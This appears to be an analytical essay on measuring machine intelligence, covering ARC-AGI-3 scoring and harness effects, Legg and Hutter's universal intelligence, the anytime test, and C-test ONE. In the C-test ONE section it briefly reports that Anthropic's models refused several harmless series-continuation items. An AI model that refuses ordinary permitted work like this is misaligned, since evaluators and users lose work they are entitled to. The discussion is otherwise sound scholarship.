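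In 2019 Chollet predicted that a successful solver might write programs, but he expected its developers to start by building a special language out of Core Knowledge. Frieder instead used a general language model with 176 billion parameters. Such models are trained on far more knowledge than Chollet's list allows, so his original recommendation would exclude them from the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues that limiting the knowledge a puzzle requires keeps the comparison with people fair. This removes the advantage of knowing history or chemistry, but not the advantage of being trained on a great deal of computer code.

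### Scoring actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the demonstration pairs with games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* how the benchmark is scored. ARC Prize counts the actions a system takes on each level, compares that number with a baseline from people playing for the first time, and combines the results across all the games. A score of 100% means the system completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. This scoring is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than that of earlier versions of ARC-AGI, because it measures how much experience a system needs. It is still an approximation, because it counts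 every action equally, whether the action reveals a rule or nothing at all.

The scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise at the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's earlier reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

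ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" also preserves its reasoning between requests. The main results of 2026 were:

| Month | System | Games | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best verified model | Semi-private | 0.51% | Zeng and colleagues |
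| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.78% | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with the Schema harness | Public | 99% | Zeng and colleagues |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | Winning contest entry | Contest | 72.56% | Faisal |

The July score of 99% is weaker evidence than it looks because Zeng and colleagues could study the public games while designing Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They also used a second model to replay any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The July result therefore falls short of developer-aware generalisation. The September result is stronger evidence because the games were not public and the adapter contains no method for solving them.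 GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter by December.

One model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, which makes it hard to treat the score as a measure of the model alone. OpenAI's experience also weakens the link between ARC-AGI-3 and general ability, since a model could solve a famous mathematical problem while scoring under 8%. A low score, at least, can poorly predict what a model can do elsewhere.

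### Saturation and redesign

Hernández-Orallo complains that several versions of ARC have "saturated as usual, forcing a complete redesign". He blames hand-made tasks whose difficulty depends on human performance. He and Dowe gave a similar warning in 2012, seven years before ARC appeared. They wrote that tests chosen because machines fail them are like CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Such tests, they said, distinguish people from current machines but need replacing as the machines improve. ARC Prize's stated design principle, "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", is very close to what they warned against.

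ARC Prize accepts that its tests need replacing. Its stated aim is to measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning, so it makes a new version when the old one no longer shows a gap. On that view, saturation is itself a finding. Saturation was also only part of the reason for the redesign, because Chollet had already written in 2019 that an interactive format would be better. But the approach works only while people are ahead. The first version lasted about five years, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months before a model reached 99.9%. A system that learns a game in half as many actions as the human baseline gets the same 100% as one that only matches it, so the scale cannot rank systems that have overtaken people.

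Generating the tasks does not by itself prevent saturation. The C-test's items were generated, and an undergraduate's program beat people on it within five years. Generation does let designers extend the same scale upwards by producing items with a higher computed difficulty, whereas ARC's designers have had to invent a new kind of task. But the variety of ARC's hand-made puzzles kept it useful for longer than the original C-test, which supports Chollet's claim that variety makes shortcuts harder to find.

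Hernández-Orallo also suspects that checking ARC for unquestionability, by looking for rival rules of similar complexity, "may expose the weakness" of the benchmark, but he gives no count of faulty puzzles. The contest results put some limit on how bad the problem could be. A system that scores 91.25% must have found the designer's intended answer to most of the hidden puzzles, which would be unlikely if many of them had many equally good answers. But the contest allows two answers for each test grid, so a solver can submit two rival answers and still get full credit. A high score therefore cannot show that the puzzles are unquestionable.

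## Whether one test can measure every kind of mind

ARC measures systems against human performance, so its scale ends where human performance does. Hernández-Orallo has spent much of his career looking for a test without that limit, which he and his colleagues call a universal test. "Universal" can mean three things: that any system can take the test, whether a person, a chimpanzee or a program; that the test averages performance over every environment a computer could simulate; or that it places all minds on a single scale. A test can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. For example, an ape or a robot could play a game in which pressing a button earns a reward, but the game covers only one task.

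### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of universal intelligence combines an average over all environments with a single scale. An agent acts, and its environment answers each action with an observation and a reward. With μ standing for an environment, the formula is:

universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment. V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight.

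Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept the idea behind Legg and Hutter's formula, that intelligence is success in a wide range of environments. But they argue, as Legg and Hutter admit, that nobody could use the formula as a test. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, and requires infinitely many environments with endless interaction in each. The result also depends on the reference machine, since one machine might give half the total weight to an environment that gets almost none on another.

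They also object that simple environments count for far too much. By their estimate, environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less carry about 95% of the weight. If the weights add up to 1, an agent that earns the full reward in those few environments and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.95, which beats an agent that earns 90% of the reward in every environment. Many of the simplest environments are also useless for comparing agents, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

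### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed their anytime test to keep the generality of this definition without its infinite sums. They wanted it to work for any biological or artificial system, present or future, at any level of ability and any speed. An examiner should be able to stop the test at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

They restricted the environments accordingly. Each environment must respond promptly, and the agent must always be able to affect its later rewards. Rewards range from −1 to 1 and average zero for an agent that acts at random, so such an agent gains nothing by acting more often.

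One of their examples is a 9 × 9 grid on which two objects, Good and Evil, each repeat a fixed sequence of moves. At each step the player receives:

reward = 1 / (distance to Good + 1) − 1 / (distance to Evil + 1)

A player on Good's square, with Evil five squares away, gets 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Nobody tells the player the rule. If Good always moves left, the player does best by finding Good and then moving left every turn. Longer sequences of moves make the environment more complex.

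The test starts with the simplest environment available and allows one microsecond for it. After each environment, the testing program adjusts both settings:

new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)

new time = old time × 1.5

A player who averages 0.8 at complexity 10 moves up to 14, while one who averages −0.4 moves down to 8. Each environment appears at most once, and the final score is the average reward over all the environments played.

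These rules put people at a disadvantage. Suppose a person needs one second to act. The first 35 environments end before the person can respond, and each counts as zero. Because the time allowed keeps growing, a test lasting an hour reaches only its 53rd environment. Even with perfect play in the last 18, the person would average about a third, whereas a program that acts within microseconds could score close to 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe meant speed to count, but they also offer a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time, and running both would show whether a low scorer is slow or unintelligent. They also let the examiner start a player known to be slow with longer times, though players who start at different settings no longer take quite the same test.

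They call their proposal the first general and feasible test of intelligence. It is feasible in that a computer can carry out every step, but they leave open how long it would take to assess a person or an ape, and whether that would be practical. An environment's complexity is also an unreliable guide to its difficulty. An environment may need a long program only because of one elaborate region, which the player can reach only by one particular sequence of ten moves. With two choices at each move, a player acting at random would get there once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would otherwise find the environment simple. Hernández-Orallo later proposed measuring the complexity of the solution instead, which avoids this problem.

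### People against a learning algorithm

In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised, Insa Cabrera (2011) tried out a prototype of a universal test. He gave the same tasks to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The tasks came from a very general class of environments built for the project. For the prototype to succeed, he required that the algorithm's results make sense and that the gap between the algorithm and the people match the real difference in their intelligence.

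The prototype failed the second condition because people did not score clearly higher. The thesis then considers better ways of adapting the complexity, adding social behaviour, and making the results more reliable.

This failure may mean that the environments were a poor sample of what intelligence is for, with too few problems that required more than a simple table of estimates. It could also mean that people really are no better than Q-learning in abstract environments that offer none of the cues they normally rely on. The trial could not show which explanation was right, because it assumed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning and judged the test by whether its scores matched that assumption. The trial therefore relied on a human standard to validate a test that was meant to do without one.

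### Chollet's case for a human frame of reference

Chollet likened the anytime test to his own idea of a "teacher" program that sets the tasks, and did not reject the test altogether. But he argued that researchers should measure specifically human-like intelligence, and that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

Chollet begins with the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. He notes that the problems in our universe are far from an even mixture of all possible ones. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight, so some agents score better than others. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a universal measure, but it does mean someone has to choose the weights. Legg and Hutter do so when they pick a reference machine.

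Chollet argues that human intelligence is specialised. His best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. People can find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a flat surface, in time roughly proportional to the number of points. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to always go to the farthest remaining point. He thinks this is because evolution equipped people to find their way around a landscape. Similarly, people are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and practically helpless in four.

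This is good evidence that human intelligence is not a universal method that engineers could copy. It is weaker evidence against universal tests, because a test can include tasks that people do badly. The route-finding studies are a small example. They compare people with a simple algorithm on a task that people are poorly suited to, and the result is still easy to interpret.

Chollet's next premise is that the value of any range of tasks is subjective. People would not be interested in a system whose abilities had nothing in common with their own, and might not even recognise it as intelligent. He notes that they seldom think of an octopus's camouflage as intelligence, even though it is complex and adaptable. He seems right about how people use the word, but his premise only requires testers to state which tasks they value. Someone who studies octopuses could choose a different range of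 tasks from someone who builds office assistants.

The conclusion therefore rests mainly on Chollet's last premise, that human-relevant tasks are the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess "at this time". He offers little separate support for it. The grid with Good and Evil has no particular relevance to human life, yet an examiner can say exactly how well a player did, though not whether doing well matters. Insa Cabrera's trial ran into that difficulty. Chollet makes a good case that human tasks are the sensible place to start. But because the premise is limited to "this time", it is a claim about the state of research in 2019, which is too little to show that a human frame is necessary in principle.

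Chollet also accuses Universal Psychometrics, together with Legg and Hutter, of rejecting anthropocentrism and seeking to measure all intelligence against "a single absolute scale". The description fits Legg and Hutter, and it fits Hernández-Orallo's earlier anytime test, which produces one number. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expressly decline to define intelligence as a set of separate values, and Insa Cabrera likewise gives the aim as putting people, animals and machines on the same scale. The description fits Universal Psychometrics less well, because that programme concerns mental abilities, in the plural. A doctor can measure any patient's eyesight and blood pressure without adding them together, and psychometrics can likewise be extended to machines and animals without producing a single total.

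### C-test ONE

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo introduced C-test ONE, which uses a language model as its reference machine. A "program" is now a description in words or code, and its length is the number of bits the model needs to encode it. A phrase that the model assigns a probability of one in 1,024 takes 10 bits, however many letters it has, so ordinary phrases take fewer bits than odd ones. As in Levin's Kt, the difficulty also includes the logarithm of the running time, which is measured as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model produces while working out the answer.

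One item interleaves three lists and begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The test-taker sees thirteen terms, which include all three levels of Michelin star, four days of the week and four tastes. The reference machine, a small model called Qwen3-14B, could not continue the series unaided. It also failed with the hint "basic tastes", because it went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. With the hint "5 basic tastes", it supplied the missing "umami" and continued correctly. The item's difficulty is 41.8 bits, of which 31.6 come from that hint and 10.2 from the 1,184 tokens the model used.

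Another language model generated 151 such items. Of these, 107 reliably produced the same series, 71 of those had no rival continuation of similar complexity, and Qwen3-14B could continue 51 of those correctly, with or without a hint. Hernández-Orallo calls these 51 certified. He gave them to 12 language models, allowed each model three attempts at the next five terms of each series, and accepted an answer only if all five terms were right.

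The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that every increase in difficulty lowered the success rate. This is strong for a difficulty computed without using anybody's answers, but some of it arises because complicated patterns take longer to describe. The number of characters in an item's original description alone gives a correlation of −0.68. The measure in bits has a clearer advantage among the harder items for the six strongest models, with a correlation of −0.48 compared with −0.31 for the character count. With two other small models as reference machines, which certified fewer items, the overall correlations were −0.53 and −0.72.

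Hernández-Orallo's larger aim was to produce items that the best models could not yet solve. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 12 models, mostly failed on items above 190 bits, and the hardest item reached 380. Only ten certified items are in that range. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts, and the six strongest models all failed seven of them on most attempts. The results for Anthropic's models are harder to interpret. These models refused at least once on eight of the ten items, so Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass a refused request to a different model, and he counted the remaining refusals as failures. Other models supplied roughly two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, may solve items that these 12 could not.

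The hardest item shows a weakness at the top of the scale. It takes words in turn from four lists related to *A Christmas Carol*, spells them backwards and numbers them, so that "clergyman", "marley", "scrooge" and "silent" become "namygrelc1", "yelram2", "egoorcs3" and "tnelis4". Each list has four words, and the test-taker sees thirteen terms. The next five include the last words of three lists, among them "joy", which follows "silent", "jingle" and "deck". The lists then start again, although none repeats in the terms shown. Even a solver who recognises the openings of Christmas carols can't know that "joy" comes next or that the list ends there. The item scores 380 bits largely because a hint has to supply this missing information. Hernández-Orallo counted a similar gap in the Fibonacci item as a flaw. The other hard items need not share the problem, but each one matters because there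 are only ten.

### Human culture in the scale

C-test ONE keeps only one of the three aims behind the word "universal", the single scale. Apes and people who don't read English cannot take it. It consists entirely of series, with no environments to act in. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that Western culture dominates its content, and he has not yet given the test to people.

Hernández-Orallo also concedes a good deal to Chollet here. He once wanted a test that relied on computational ideas alone, but he now presents it as an advantage that the difficulties reflect human language and culture. In one respect he goes further than Chollet would, since the item about tastes depends on having learned that there is a fifth taste.

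*SuperARC*, a test that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in 2026, takes the opposite approach. By Hernández-Orallo's account, it consists mostly of binary sequences of increasing algorithmic complexity, and its designers treat cultural knowledge as contamination. He objects that the list of sequences is fixed and that nobody checked whether they had other plausible continuations. The test's main finding is that language models, when asked for the pattern behind a sequence, mostly reply with the equivalent of "print the sequence". He considers this unsurprising in such a narrow setting. For a short binary string, a program that prints the digits may indeed be about as short as any rule that generates them. But he is criticizing a competitor's test, and two of his three objections concern how the designers chose and checked the sequences, so they would not apply to a better-made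 test that also left culture out.

Hernández-Orallo measures difficulty using language that people supply, but he does not think human ability should limit the scale, so an item can be harder than any person could manage. He also argues that the choice of language model used as the reference machine matters little, because the abilities of the 12 models under one reference machine are nearly proportional to their abilities under another, with correlations of 0.985 or higher. But all three reference machines learned from human text, and two belong to the same family. Their agreement suggests that the scale is stable among models trained on human text, and leaves open whether a mind formed in some other way would find the same items hard.
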